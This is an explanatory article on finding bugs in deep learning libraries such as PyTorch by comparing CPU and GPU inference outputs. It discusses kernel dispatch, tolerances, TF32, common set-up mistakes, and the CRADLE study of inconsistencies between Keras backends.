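# Differential testing of deep learning libraries by comparing CPU and GPU inference results

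## Deep learning libraries and the problem of the expected output

A deep learning library is software for building and running neural networks. PyTorch and TensorFlow are two of the most popular. A programmer describes a network in a few lines of Python, and the library does the arithmetic, usually on a CPU (the general-purpose processor found in every computer) or a GPU (a chip that performs many small calculations at once). Like all large programs, these libraries contain bugs, which can cause wrong results in any application that depends on them.

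One way to find such bugs is to run the same trained network on the same input on both the CPU and the GPU, then compare the outputs. If they differ by a lot, one of the two computations may be wrong. This comparison is useful because a neural network's output can't be checked as simply as a sorting routine's, where a tester just checks that the list is sorted. This is partly because of how the libraries work and partly because of what the networks are.

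### One convolution, from Python to the processor

A neural network is a chain of steps that each take an array of numbers (a *tensor*), transform it and pass the result on. An *operator* is one such step as the library defines it, for example addition, matrix multiplication or convolution. PyTorch has more than 3,500 built-in operators, counting variants, according to PyTorch's *Operator Registration* (2025). A *kernel* is the routine that carries out an operator on one kind of hardware, so an operator often has several kernels.

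Convolution, the standard operator of image recognition, makes a good example. It slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. For a grey-scale image x, a filter w and a constant b (the bias), the output at row i and column j is

y[i, j] = b + Σₘ Σₙ w[m, n] · x[i + m, j + n]

The formula determines the answer but not the order of the additions or how to divide them among a processor's cores. Programmers often also call the filter a "kernel", which is unrelated to a kernel in the sense of a routine.

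Choi, in *Pytorch Convolution*, traced one such call through PyTorch's source code to an NVIDIA GPU:

1. The programmer creates a layer with `nn.Conv2d` and applies it to an image. The layer's Python code passes the image, the weights and a few settings to a function called `conv2d`.
2. `conv2d` leads out of Python into PyTorch's C++ core. As Orenstein (2026), in *How Does the Dispatcher Work?*, explains, a file named `native_functions.yaml` lists the built-in operators, and the build system reads it to connect each Python name with its C++ code.
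3. The C++ version of `conv2d` checks that the image and the bias use the same number format, and adds a batch dimension if the programmer supplied a single image. It then calls a more general convolution operator.
4. That operator works out which routine suits this particular input. For an ordinary convolution on an NVIDIA GPU the choice falls on `cudnn_convolution`.
5. After several more layers of wrapping, PyTorch calls `cudnnConvolutionForward`. This function belongs to cuDNN, which NVIDIA describes as a library of highly tuned routines for neural networks, and the multiplying and adding happen there.

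Supermodel Tools' *_select_conv_backend Class* reproduces the code behind the fourth step, which is a long chain of conditions. For most convolutions, the code tries cuDNN first, then MIOpen (the counterpart for AMD's GPUs), then oneDNN, an open-source library optimised for Intel and Arm hardware, according to the UXL Foundation's *oneAPI Deep Neural Network Library (oneDNN) Developer Guide and Reference*. It then tries a few smaller libraries and finally PyTorch's own routines, most of which have names beginning with "Slow". A respondent in the PyTorch forum thread *Torch.nn.functional.conv2d implementation source code?* said that the fast convolutions come from cuDNN on the GPU and from oneDNN on the CPU, and that cuDNN's source code is not public.

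The choice also depends on the shape of the input, the spacing of the filter, and whether the program will later need gradients for training. Two of the routes are available only when gradients will not be needed. Two convolutions in the same model, on the same device, can therefore run on different kernels, and a test that runs only one kernel does not check the other.

In this example PyTorch picks the device-specific routine late, inside its own convolution code. For addition it does so earlier, through the *dispatcher*, the part of PyTorch that matches operators with kernels. In *Let's talk about the PyTorch dispatcher*, the PyTorch developer Edward Yang (ezyang, 2020) pictured the dispatcher's tables as a grid, with operators along one side and *dispatch keys* along the other. A dispatch key is a label such as CPU or CUDA (NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs), and each cell holds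 the code for one operator and one key. Every tensor carries the keys that apply to it. When a program adds two tensors stored on a GPU, the dispatcher reads their keys and runs the code in the CUDA cell of the addition row.

Some keys have nothing to do with hardware, and their code runs before the call reaches the kernel for the device. One belongs to autograd, which does the bookkeeping that training needs. Another belongs to autocast, an optional feature that, as Orenstein explains, switches some operators to 16-bit numbers for speed and others to 32-bit numbers for accuracy.

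A CPU run and a GPU run of the same model share much of their code, including the Python layer, the argument checks and the reshaping, but they use different kernels.

There can also be a compiler in between. *Deep Learning Library Testing* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) divides the software into frameworks such as PyTorch, hardware libraries such as cuDNN, and compilers, which rewrite a model to run faster on the hardware. *Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined the repositories listed on Papers with Code, a site that pairs machine learning papers with their code, and found that about 97% used only PyTorch's default mode, which runs each operator as soon as Python reaches it, without a compiler.

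### Training, inference and randomness

*Training* sets a network's weights by repeating two passes. The forward pass computes an output from an input. The backward pass measures how far that output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. *Inference* runs only the forward pass of the trained network, without changing its weights. A *pre-trained model* is a network whose structure and weights are already fixed.

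Training is hard to test because it involves randomness. The weights usually start from random values, and the training examples often arrive in random order, so two training runs on a correct library can produce different networks. Fixing the *seeds*, the starting values of the random number generators, helps on one device, but according to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), results may still differ between CPU and GPU with identical seeds.

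The backward pass adds further variation. The same notes cover four GPU implementations of attention, the central operator in today's language models. All four have a deterministic forward pass, but only one has a deterministic backward pass unless the programmer requests determinism.

Inference on a pre-trained model avoids most of the nondeterminism of training. Pham, Lutellier and colleagues (2019) therefore tested only inference on pre-trained models in *CRADLE*, an early and influential tool for testing deep learning libraries. They expected these models to behave deterministically because their weights do not change.

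Two runs of the same model on the same GPU may give different results, even without a comparison to the CPU. cuDNN has an optional benchmarking feature that times several convolution algorithms for each new input size and keeps the fastest. Because timings vary, the next run may choose a different algorithm, and that algorithm may itself be nondeterministic. To avoid these differences, testers can disable both benchmarking and nondeterministic algorithms in PyTorch, with some loss of speed.

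### No answer key

A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether a test's output is right or wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use *test oracle problem* to mean the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input.

The label that a person gave a picture does not work as an oracle for testing the library that runs an image classifier, as Pham and colleagues explain with a small example. Suppose a model that reads handwritten digits, computed exactly as its designers specified, outputs "7" for a picture of a "1". A correct library should then output "7", even though it is the wrong digit. If a faulty library outputs "9", a tester who looks only at the label will blame the model. If a faulty library outputs "1" by accident, the answer matches the label and the tester misses the bug.

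Comparing the output with the label therefore tests the model and the library together, so the test can fail when the library is correct and pass when it is broken.

In principle, each input has one expected output, because every operator has a mathematical definition and all the weights are fixed. But the calculation is too long to do by hand. In one run that Pham and colleagues examined, the image classifier InceptionResNetV2 made 781 calls to library functions, many of them on large arrays. A program that did the calculation would be another implementation of the same operators, with bugs of its own.

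### Using a second implementation as the oracle

*Differential testing* does not require a known expected output. It gives the same input to two or more implementations and uses a difference in output as the oracle. The method goes back to *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998), which describes its use on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and nobody knows beforehand what the translated version of a randomly generated program should print. McKeeman noted that the usual remedy, a regression test that checks whether a result has changed since last time, is useless unless someone knows the old result was right. Instead of having people work out the answers, he used machine time to compile each generated program with several compilers and run the translated versions, keeping the cases where the results differed or where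 only some of the runs crashed or looped forever.

McKeeman called a difference between compilers' results a "candidate" for a bug-exposing test, and a person still had to examine each one. Two correct compilers may differ because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler writer and places no requirements on certain invalid programs. McKeeman therefore regenerated each suspicious program with built-in checks, such as one that caught attempts to shift a number by more bits than it has, and discarded the programs that broke the standard. His test programs printed fractional numbers to only a few digits because he was not interested in differences caused by rounding.

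Neural networks bring back both difficulties, and rounding is far more troublesome there, since nearly every number a network computes is a rounded one.

He also thought that the method suits software that already works fairly well, because very few tests then produce a difference and each difference is worth an engineer's time. If the software is bad, the tool just adds to a backlog of reports. His developers had made this point to him with retorts like "Nobody would do that."

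### Two meanings of "backend"

McKeeman could compare a compiler with other compilers. Testers of deep learning libraries have found second implementations in two places, and researchers call both "backends".

The older usage of "backend" comes from Keras, a Python library that let programmers write a model once and run it on TensorFlow, CNTK or Theano, which each implemented the mathematics separately. Pham and colleagues use "backend" for one of these three libraries together with the code that connects it to Keras. *Library backend* is a clearer name. They count NVIDIA's GPU software, CUDA, as part of the TensorFlow backend. CRADLE runs the same pre-trained models on all three backends and compares the results.

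PyTorch's developers usually say "backend" to mean the set of kernels that one library uses for one kind of hardware. This is a *device backend*, and PyTorch's CPU kernels and CUDA kernels are two examples. The developers also use the word for the vendor libraries within a device backend. PyTorch's *torch.backends* (2020) lists cuDNN and oneDNN (under its old name, MKL-DNN) alongside CPU and CUDA. A paper that reports inconsistencies "between backends" may therefore be comparing two libraries, such as TensorFlow and CNTK, or a CPU and a GPU, and readers have to check which.

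Two libraries expect different input formats and offer different interfaces, so the tester has to write code that translates the model for each, and a difference in the results may come from the translation. Comparing CPU and GPU results within one library avoids this step. The tester loads one model, copies its weights and the input to the GPU, runs the same Python program again and copies the result back. PyTorch documents one convolution operator for both devices, so both kernels are meant to implement the same definition, whereas separate libraries may define an operator differently.

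The CPU and GPU kernels also come largely from different developers. NVIDIA's engineers write cuDNN and a separate open-source project maintains oneDNN, so the two are less likely to contain the same mistake, though they still could. Because outsiders cannot read cuDNN's source, comparing its results with another library's is one of the few ways they can check it.

How independent the CPU and GPU implementations are depends on the hardware. The UXL Foundation lists Intel GPUs among the targets of oneDNN, so an Intel CPU and an Intel GPU may both run code from that library. PyTorch also lets makers of new accelerators use the CPU for operators they have not yet implemented. Wen and colleagues, who tested Apple's and Huawei's chips among others, found that some operators run on the CPU without warning. The test then compares a CPU kernel with itself, and the results match even if the kernel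 is wrong.

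## Running one model on CPU and GPU, and what a disagreement is taken to prove

The whole comparison fits in a short program. In pseudocode:

```
weights = load("model.pt")
x = preprocess(image)              # once, on the CPU
save(x, "input.pt")

cpu_model = build_network()        # two separate objects
gpu_model = build_network()
for m in (cpu_model, gpu_model):
    m.load_weights(weights)
    m.eval()                       # evaluation mode
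gpu_model.to("cuda")

with gradients switched off:
    out_cpu = cpu_model(x)
    out_gpu = gpu_model(copy of x on "cuda")

out_gpu = copy of out_gpu on the CPU
deviation = max(|out_cpu - out_gpu|)
if not (deviation <= tolerance): report(x, deviation)
```

The program prepares the input once and saves it, so both runs start from the same numbers and the tester can repeat a suspicious case later. Evaluation mode switches certain layers to their inference behavior. Gradient tracking must be off in both runs because PyTorch may choose a different convolution kernel when it is on.

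Copying the GPU's output back also makes the program wait for it. PyTorch queues work for the GPU and carries on, but according to PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* it synchronises automatically when it copies data between devices. If the GPU run crashes, the error may therefore appear some lines after the call that caused it. Setting the environment variable `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1` makes PyTorch wait after each call, so the error appears at that call.

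The condition in the last line is written indirectly so that it catches NaN ("not a number"), which represents an invalid result such as 0/0. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) warns that very large inputs may give a finite result on one device and infinity or NaN on the other. Comparisons such as `>` evaluate to false when either value is NaN, so the simpler `if deviation > tolerance` would miss a NaN.

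A user of NVIDIA's developer forum ran nearly this program in *Numerical Precision Difference (f32) between CPU (MKL) and GPU (cuDNN)*, on a network small enough to check by hand. The network has one 3×3 convolution with four filters, followed by a layer that sums the outputs. Every weight is 1, every bias is 0, and every pixel of the 8×8 input is 1/7. Each convolution output should be 9/7, and there are 4 × 6 × 6 = 144 of them, so the sum should be 144 × 9/7 = 185.142857...

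The CPU gave 185.14287 and the GPU 185.14285 in *float32*, the 32-bit format that most networks use, which has about seven significant decimal digits. In float64, which has about 16, the difference shrank from 0.000015 to 0.00000000000006. With pixels of 1 or 0.5, which binary can represent exactly, the two results were identical to the last bit.

The user called the float32 difference "significant" and asked whether it was expected. Float32 numbers between 128 and 256 are 2⁻¹⁶ apart, or about 0.0000153. The two answers are adjacent float32 numbers, so their difference is the smallest possible at that size.

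### The argument from a difference to a defect

A *deviation* is any numerical difference between two outputs, however small. The *tolerance* is the largest deviation that the tester accepts as normal, and a *disagreement* is a deviation above the tolerance, or a crash or error on one side only. A *defect* is code that breaks the operator's specification, as opposed to code that merely rounds differently. The step from a disagreement to a defect is an argument with three premises:

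1. Both runs carried out the same task, with the same network, weights, input and number format.
2. The specification fixes one answer for that task.
3. The deviation exceeds what correct arithmetic can produce.

Therefore at least one of the two implementations has a defect.

The reasoning is short. Call the specified answer y, the CPU's output c and the GPU's output g, and suppose that rounding can move a correct implementation at most e away from y. If both implementations are correct, then

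|c − g| ≤ |c − y| + |y − g| ≤ 2e

A deviation larger than 2e therefore means that at least one output is further than e from the right answer. The inequality stays the same if c and g are swapped, so further evidence is needed to tell whether c, g or both are at fault.

By this argument, agreement between the devices doesn't prove that their results are correct. If the correct output y is 10 and both devices return 12, the deviation is zero. The same happens when the bug is in code that both runs share, such as the argument checks. The forum user's network would also miss many errors. Because all its weights equal 1 and all its pixels are the same, a kernel that applied the filter's weights in the wrong order would still return 185.14.

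Inferring a library bug from a crash on only one device doesn't require the third premise, but it still requires the first two. For example, a GPU with too little memory for the model will stop with an error even if the library has no bug.

Like McKeeman, testers in other fields describe their results cautiously. *NEZHA*, which applies differential testing to security software and file-format readers, marks each discrepancy as a "potential bug". A disagreement not caused by a defect is a *false alarm*.

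Each premise can fail. The first concerns the tester's own script, so it is worth checking before blaming the library. The second fails for some operations, such as PyTorch's linear algebra functions on infinite inputs, for which the library guarantees nothing. The third depends on how well the tester knows e.

### Training mode on one side or both

Two common kinds of layer behave differently in training and in inference. *Dropout* sets a random share of its inputs to zero during training, so that the network does not come to rely on any one of them, and does nothing in inference. *Batch normalisation* rescales its input using a mean and a variance, which it computes from the current batch during training. In inference it uses averages stored during training. A newly built PyTorch model is in training mode until the program calls `eval()`. Switching gradients off does not change the mode,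 though the two are easy to confuse because programs often do both together.

If a tester forgets to call `eval()` on both devices, dropout will usually drop different values on the CPU and the GPU, even with the same seed, and the outputs will differ widely. Batch normalisation causes smaller differences, since both devices compute the same mean from the same batch, but the differences are large when only one device is in evaluation mode. Each run in training mode also updates the stored averages, so a tester who runs a model on the CPU, notices the mistake, calls `eval()` and then runs the same model on the GPU is testing a slightly different network.

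A missing `eval()` call can be wrongly blamed for a disagreement between CPU and GPU because it is such a common mistake. The user who posted *Getting different results when running inference using GPU versus CPU* had an image segmentation network with five batch normalisation layers, and the code shown never called `eval()`. But the outputs already differed after the first layer, a convolution, which works the same way in training and evaluation modes. Its first two values were −0.2016 and 0.3093 on the GPU and −0.4159 and −1.3772 on the CPU, and the user had checked that the weights were identical.

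The user then reproduced the problem in a toy network with no dropout or batch normalisation, reloading the weights from a file and copying the same input to both devices. One of the ten outputs was 0.2304 on the GPU and 0.1660 on the CPU. Neither rounding nor reduced precision produces a gap that large in four small layers, so this is a good candidate for a defect. The user thought the GPU was correct because the full network's output image looked right there. That is reasonable evidence for the full network, but the toy network has random weights, so its output can't be judged by eye.

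### Two inputs instead of one

Before an image reaches the first layer, the program decodes the file, resizes and crops the picture, and rescales the pixel values. Several of these steps have more than one correct version. Resizing methods, for instance, weight neighbouring pixels differently. If the CPU script uses one image library and the GPU script another, the model receives different inputs on the two devices, and the difference in the outputs reflects that.

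Li (2025), in *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, compared 19 PyTorch models on a CPU with the same models on a GPU and in compiled form, and listed mismatched resizing among the threats to the results. The study's printed test program correctly decodes each image once, but it moves the result to the two devices before an optional resizing step, so a CPU kernel resizes one copy and a GPU kernel resizes the other. This is harmless with the printed settings, because the images are already 224 pixels wide and the step only rounds sizes down to a multiple of 32. With a multiple of 64, the step would shrink the images, and any difference between the two resizing kernels would be attributed to the model.

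Batch size is also part of the input. Mathematically, an image gives the same output whether it goes through the network alone or with 31 others. But PyTorch does not guarantee bitwise identical results in the two cases, because its routines process a whole batch together instead of looping over its items. The CPU and GPU runs should therefore use the same batch.

### Lower precision on the GPU

GPU programs often use 16-bit numbers for speed. Autocast, PyTorch's automatic mixed precision, is off by default, but a GPU script written for deployment may turn it on. If a tester reuses that script and the CPU script leaves autocast off, the two runs use different number formats, and the tester is measuring the effect of 16-bit arithmetic.

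*TensorFloat-32* (TF32), available on NVIDIA GPUs since the Ampere generation (2020), is harder to notice because the tensors are still labelled float32. A float32 number has a sign, 8 bits for the exponent, which sets its scale, and 23 bits for the mantissa, which holds its digits. TF32 keeps the sign and exponent but only 10 bits of the mantissa, according to *Precision and Accelerating*, from the medical imaging library MONAI. The GPU shortens the inputs to TF32, multiplies them, and adds up the products in full float32.

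In an example from PyTorch, multiplying two random 10,240 × 10,240 matrices on an A100 GPU took 0.016 seconds with TF32 and 0.11 seconds without it. The largest error, relative to the average size of the results, was 0.0022 with TF32 and 0.000039 without it. TF32 was about seven times faster, but its largest error was more than fifty times larger.

PyTorch allowed TF32 by default from version 1.7, and users thought the results were bugs. In *PyTorch and TensorFloat32*, the library's developers collected the complaints. Multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix changed it, and multiplying 1.0 by 1.0001 as one-by-one matrices gave exactly 1, because the next TF32 number after 1 is about 1.00098. Many users had noticed the problem by comparing GPU results with CPU results. In *CPU/GPU results inconsistent with matrix multiplication*, Zvant ruled out data copying as the cause and found no error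 when adding matrices. After Zvant turned TF32 off, the remaining error looked reasonable.

In version 1.12, the PyTorch developers then turned TF32 off by default for matrix multiplication but left it on for convolution, since very few of the complaints seemed to involve convolution. Both defaults are unchanged in 2026. A tester who wants full precision throughout has to set `torch.backends.cudnn.conv.fp32_precision` to `"ieee"`, which replaces the older `allow_tf32` switch that is being phased out. Setting the value is safer than reading it, since a user who printed a related setting, in *Influence of `torch.backends.cudnn.fp32_precision`*, got only "none".

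The forum user with the 1/7 pixels missed this distinction. The script set the precision of matrix multiplication to "highest" to disable TF32, which does not change the switch for convolutions. That switch only permits TF32, and cuDNN evidently did not use it here. TF32 would have stored 1/7 as about 0.142822, and the final sum would have been about 185.098 instead of 185.14285.

TF32 is documented behaviour, so a deviation that comes from it is not a defect. Whether leaving it on is a set-up error depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone looking for faulty kernels should switch it off, because its larger deviation hides smaller faults. Someone checking whether users will get the same answers on both devices should keep the defaults and accept a larger tolerance. The error from TF32 also varies by GPU. On AMD's MI300, the TF32 path rounds down as it adds, which leaves a small negative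 bias. According to PyTorch, NVIDIA's error is between a third and a half of AMD's.

### Two names for one model

In PyTorch, `x.to("cuda")` on a tensor returns a copy on the GPU and leaves `x` where it was. The same call on a model moves the model itself and returns the same object. A programmer in *Moving tensors between devices* who had looked into this guessed that the model call returns the object only so that people can chain calls. The user who started *Model.to(device) vs. tensor.to(device)* found the difference counterintuitive, since PyTorch normally marks in-place methods with a trailing underscore, as in `add_()`.

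A tester can easily write this:

```
model_ref = model.to("cpu")
model_tgt = model.to("cuda")
```

Both names refer to the same model, which is on the GPU after the second line. If the program then passes a CPU tensor to `model_ref`, PyTorch stops with a device mismatch error, which exposes the mistake. But some programs include a helper that moves each input to the model's device. Both runs then take place on the GPU, the deviation is zero or close to it, and the test passes without having used a CPU kernel.

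The program printed in Li's study contains exactly these two steps. It also counts every error as a failed check, so a run with a GPU as the target would report a failure for every model that accepts an image, even if the kernels were correct. Li describes the printed code as sanitised, so the experiments may have used a different version.

Of the study's 672 checks, 72.0% passed, and rounding was probably not the main cause of the failures. Loosening the absolute tolerance from 0.000001 to 0.001 raised passes only from 120 to 124 out of 168. Li attributes the failures mainly to small numerical differences, but most of those would have passed at the looser tolerance. Large deviations, reordered outputs, missing operators and set-up errors would explain the results better.

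The same listing can also pass a model without comparing any of its outputs. It keeps only the tensors from a model's output. Many object detectors return a list of dictionaries, so the program ends up with an empty list for both the CPU and the GPU and treats the two as equal.

There are two simple ways to avoid this problem. One is to finish the CPU run before moving the model, as Chait did in *CPU and GPU inference differences*. The other is to build a separate model for each device and load the same weights file into both, because freshly built networks start from random weights and would not match.

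### Repeating the test in float64

Chait's run gave differences of up to 0.00034 in a network that compresses an image into 20 numbers. A respondent, K. Frank, was not surprised. One float32 operation has a rounding error of around 0.0000001, and over many layers these errors can add up to about 0.0001. Frank suggested rerunning the model in float64, where rounding differences should shrink by about nine orders of magnitude. In the 1/7 example they shrank by more than eight orders of magnitude.

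Most set-up errors, such as a missing `eval()`, a different input image or the wrong weights, cause about the same deviation in float64 as in float32. A deviation that does not shrink in float64 is therefore not caused by rounding, and the tester should check the script before the library.

A deviation that vanishes in float64 is harder to interpret than one that persists. TF32 applies only to float32 tensors, so its effect also disappears in float64. A real defect can disappear too, if it is in a float32 kernel that the float64 run never calls.

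### A checklist for the set-up

Before treating a disagreement as a possible defect, the tester can go through these points:

- Load both models from one weights file. Copy the weights and the input back from the GPU and check that they match the CPU's exactly, with no tolerance, because copying involves no rounding.
- Check that `model.training` is false on both sides and that gradients are off on both.
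- Feed both models from the one saved tensor, with the same batch size, and do no resizing or rescaling after the copy.
- Check that neither script uses autocast or converts the model to 16 bits.
- Set the TF32 switches for matrix multiplication and for convolution explicitly. For a quick trial, the environment variable `NVIDIA_TF32_OVERRIDE=0` turns the format off, as a respondent advised Abbas, in *Cpu vs gpu (cuda) segmentation results difference*.
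- Print the device of each model's weights just before its run.
- Turn off cuDNN's benchmarking, ask for deterministic algorithms, and run each side twice. If one device disagrees with itself, sort that out first.
- Print how many numbers the program compared.
- Change one weight on one side by a large amount and confirm that the program reports it.
- Read the message behind any crash, and separate errors in the script or a lack of memory from errors in an operator.
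- Repeat the run in float64.

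## CRADLE: the same pre-trained models on three libraries

Pham and colleagues built CRADLE to compare TensorFlow, CNTK and Theano as Keras backends, using existing trained networks as test inputs. To their knowledge, they were the first to detect inconsistencies between deep learning backends and trace them to their source.

CRADLE compared libraries, not a CPU with a GPU. The differences it found came from the libraries or from the parts of Keras that connect to them. The same method can be used to compare devices, but CRADLE's bug counts can't be used to estimate how many bugs that comparison would find.

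Two of the three libraries are no longer in development. MILA, the University of Montreal's machine learning institute, had already decided to stop working on Theano when Bocco (2017) published *Announcing Theano 1.0.0*. Microsoft (2019) said that CNTK 2.7 would be the last main release, and its *CNTK* repository has been read-only since February 2026. According to Keras' *Releases*, version 2.4.0 dropped support for every library except TensorFlow. Keras 3 supports TensorFlow, JAX and PyTorch, so a tester could repeat the study with those three.

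### Measuring a difference against the correct label

CRADLE takes a pre-trained model and its validation set, which consists of labelled inputs not used to train the model. It runs every input on all three libraries, so 5,000 images require 15,000 runs. It records crashes for later review and compares the outputs of the other runs between pairs of libraries.

Testing for exact equality would be useless because Theano and CNTK never gave identical outputs, though they typically differed by 0.00001 or less. Pham and colleagues also saw no single threshold that would suit every model. LeNet1, which classifies handwritten digits, has an average confidence of 95% in its top prediction, so a drop of 15 percentage points rarely changes the answer. Betago, which plays Go, averages only 60%, so the same drop may well change its move.

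CRADLE therefore measures how far each library's output is from the correct label and compares the two distances, instead of setting a tolerance on each number in the output. The label is only a reference point, so the model may be wrong on both libraries without raising an alarm.

For classifiers, CRADLE uses the *class-based distance*. A classifier gives a confidence to every class, and sorting by confidence gives each class a rank. Each output gets a score that depends on the rank of the correct label:

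score = 2^(k − rank) if the rank is k or better, otherwise 0

The distance is the absolute difference between the two libraries' scores. The study uses k = 5, so ranks one to five score 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

For a test image of a petri dish, the image classifier InceptionResNetV2 ranked "petri dish" first when run on TensorFlow, which scores 16. On CNTK, the same model ranked "analog clock" first and did not have "petri dish" in its top five, which scores 0. The distance between the two scores is 16, the largest possible. If the model had ranked "petri dish" third on CNTK, its score there would have been 4 and the distance 12.

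The class-based distance ignores any change that does not affect the correct label's position in the top five. Suppose one library had called the petri dish a clock and the other a tennis ball, with "petri dish" in seventh place on both. Both scores, and therefore the distance, would be 0 even though the libraries gave different answers. The distance is also 0 if the correct label stays first while its confidence falls from 95% to 30%. Pham and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to find faults that affect how well a model performs on real data.

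Some models output a quantity instead of a class. For these, CRADLE uses a distance based on the *mean absolute deviation* (MAD). It first computes each library's average error against the recorded truth O, over the N numbers in the output:

δ(Y, O) = (1/N) Σᵢ |Yᵢ − Oᵢ|

It then divides the difference between the two errors by their sum:

distance = |δ(Y, O) − δ(Y′, O)| / (δ(Y, O) + δ(Y′, O))

Dave-2, for example, takes a picture from a car's dashboard camera and outputs a steering angle in radians. If the driver steered straight ahead (0) and two libraries output 0.4 and −0.1, the errors are 0.4 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

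Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the error. If the correct output is 0 and the libraries output 0.3 and −0.3, both errors are 0.3 and the distance is 0, even though the car would turn about 17 degrees left with one library and 17 degrees right with the other.

The MAD-based distance can also exaggerate small differences, since it depends only on the ratio of the errors. Angles of 0.0004 and −0.0001 give 0.6 again, though a passenger would notice neither angle. If one library matches the recorded angle exactly and the other misses it by a rounding error, the distance is 1, the maximum.

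### Choosing the thresholds

CRADLE has two settings for each distance, a threshold T and a percentage p. An input counts as *inconsistency-triggering* if its distance is at least T, and a pair of libraries counts as inconsistent if more than p per cent of the inputs are inconsistency-triggering. The recommended values are T = 8 for the class-based distance, T = 0.2 for the MAD-based distance, and p = 0 for both.

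The class-based distance is 8 or more when one library ranks the correct label first and the other does not, or when one ranks it second and the other leaves it out of the top five. A MAD-based distance of 0.2 or more means that one library's error is at least one and a half times the other's. With p set to 0, a single image out of 5,000 is enough to report the pair.

Pham and colleagues tried many combinations of these values and kept the one that caught the most inconsistencies without false positives or false negatives. They then cross-validated the choice in five rounds, each time tuning on 80% of the models and testing on the other 20%, and the thresholds held up in all of them.

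CRADLE also reports that all 12 bugs it found were real. This is less impressive than it sounds, because its thresholds were picked to produce no false positives on these models. Cross-validation partly addresses this problem, but it cannot show how the thresholds would do on other kinds of models, or on two devices whose rounding differs in other ways.

### What the runs found

The study used 30 pre-trained models and 11 datasets. Thirteen of the models classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and another three steer cars. The rest include models that read digits, play Go, and classify traffic signs, dog breeds and Pokémon. Pham and colleagues found the models in earlier papers and on GitHub, where they skipped repositories with fewer than two stars to avoid class projects and demos. They ran the models on 15 versions of Keras, from 2.0.5 to 2.2.2, but on only one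 version of each underlying library.

CRADLE defines an *inconsistency* as one model behaving differently on one pair of libraries under one version of Keras. It reported 361, but many were repeats, because a bug that survives from one Keras release to the next shows up again in each. CRADLE merges inconsistencies that have the same *pattern*, meaning the same number of inputs in each range of distances. For example, the image classifier Xception gave the same pattern on TensorFlow and CNTK under Keras 2.2.1 and 2.2.2, so CRADLE counted the two inconsistencies as one. In both versions, 10 of the 5,000 images had a distance of 16, 202 had distances from 8 to 15, and 4,456 had a distance of 0.

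That left 104 unique inconsistencies. Manual sorting took one to two hours per bug and traced them to seven bugs.

| Cause | Library backends affected | Models affected | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation formula | CNTK | 11 | 2 |
| Padding of convolutions | TensorFlow, Theano | 15 | 2 |
| Average pooling | Theano | 3 | 1 |
| Organisation of convolution parameters | CNTK, Theano | 18 | 2 |

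Five more bugs made Keras or one of the libraries crash, often because an array had the wrong shape. Excluding models that an old version did not support, 86 of 1,173 runs crashed. Three of the crash bugs appeared on all three libraries, so a test that looked only for differences between libraries would have missed them.

CRADLE found 12 bugs, which affected 28 of the 30 models. Keras's own tests had caught none of them. Most were not new, however. CRADLE tested old versions of Keras, and when it traced an inconsistency to a function, it looked for a later change that fixed it. Only three of the seven inconsistency bugs were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed two of those by publication.

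On average, each inconsistency was triggered by 21.9% of the inputs in a dataset, but these faults do not always lower a model's accuracy. Because of a batch normalisation bug, a dog-breed classifier ranked breeds differently on TensorFlow and CNTK. Yet on both libraries it ranked the correct breed first for 29.9% of the pictures and in the top five for 64.4%. The accuracy was the same because the pictures that only CNTK got right were equal in number to those that only TensorFlow got right.

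Pham and colleagues tried detecting inconsistencies by comparing accuracy. Even when any difference in accuracy counted, this method caught 305 inconsistencies and missed 35 that the class-based distance had found. Accuracy differences also provide no pattern for merging repeated inconsistencies. The MAD-based distance found only 10 unique inconsistencies on classifiers, compared with 98 for the class-based distance.

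A faulty library can also look better than a correct one. The image classifier MobileNetV2 labelled a picture of bananas "banana" on TensorFlow and "tennis ball" on CNTK and Theano. The CRADLE paper attributes the difference to the padding bug and considers "tennis ball" the output the model should give.

In this case, two libraries agreed and the third differed. The same happened when only Theano classified a groom as an Indian elephant, and when only CNTK classified a hen as an Arabian camel. A test with one CPU and one GPU has no third result for comparison.

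### A misplaced constant in batch normalisation

The petri dish became a clock because of a misplaced bracket in the formula that batch normalisation applies to each value x. In the correct formula, γ and β are learned numbers, and a small constant ε keeps the divisor away from zero:

y = γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

The Keras code for CNTK instead computed

y = γ · (x − mean) / (√variance + ε) + β

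Both formulas prevent division by zero, and both look plausible. How far apart they are depends on the variance. With ε = 0.001, the default in Keras, the divisors are:

| Variance | Correct divisor | Faulty divisor | Correct ÷ faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0316 | 0.0010 | 31.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0332 | 0.0110 | 3.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.1049 | 0.1010 | 1.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.5010 | 0.5010 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.0005 | 1.0010 | 0.9995 |

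For a value 0.02 above the mean and a variance of 0.0001, the correct code returns 0.60 before γ and β are applied, and the faulty code returns 1.82. At a variance of 1, the two results differ by only 0.05%, which is still thousands of times the rounding error of a single float32 operation but would rarely change a predicted label. Near a variance of 0.25, the formulas agree almost perfectly.

A hand-written test that feeds the layer well-scaled random numbers could therefore miss the bug if its tolerance is loose. Trained networks can contain channels whose values barely vary, and the error is large in those channels. On InceptionResNetV2, the bug changed the classification enough to trigger CRADLE for 580 of 5,000 ImageNet images.

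To infer a defect from a disagreement, a tester needs a specification that fixes one answer, and here the documentation contradicts itself. Keras' *BatchNormalization layer* page puts ε under the square root, as does Microsoft's description of CNTK's batch normalisation operator. But TensorFlow's *tf.keras.backend.batch_normalization*, the page for the lower-level helper function, still gave the faulty formula in October 2020. A tester who relied on that page would have concluded that CNTK was right and TensorFlow wrong.

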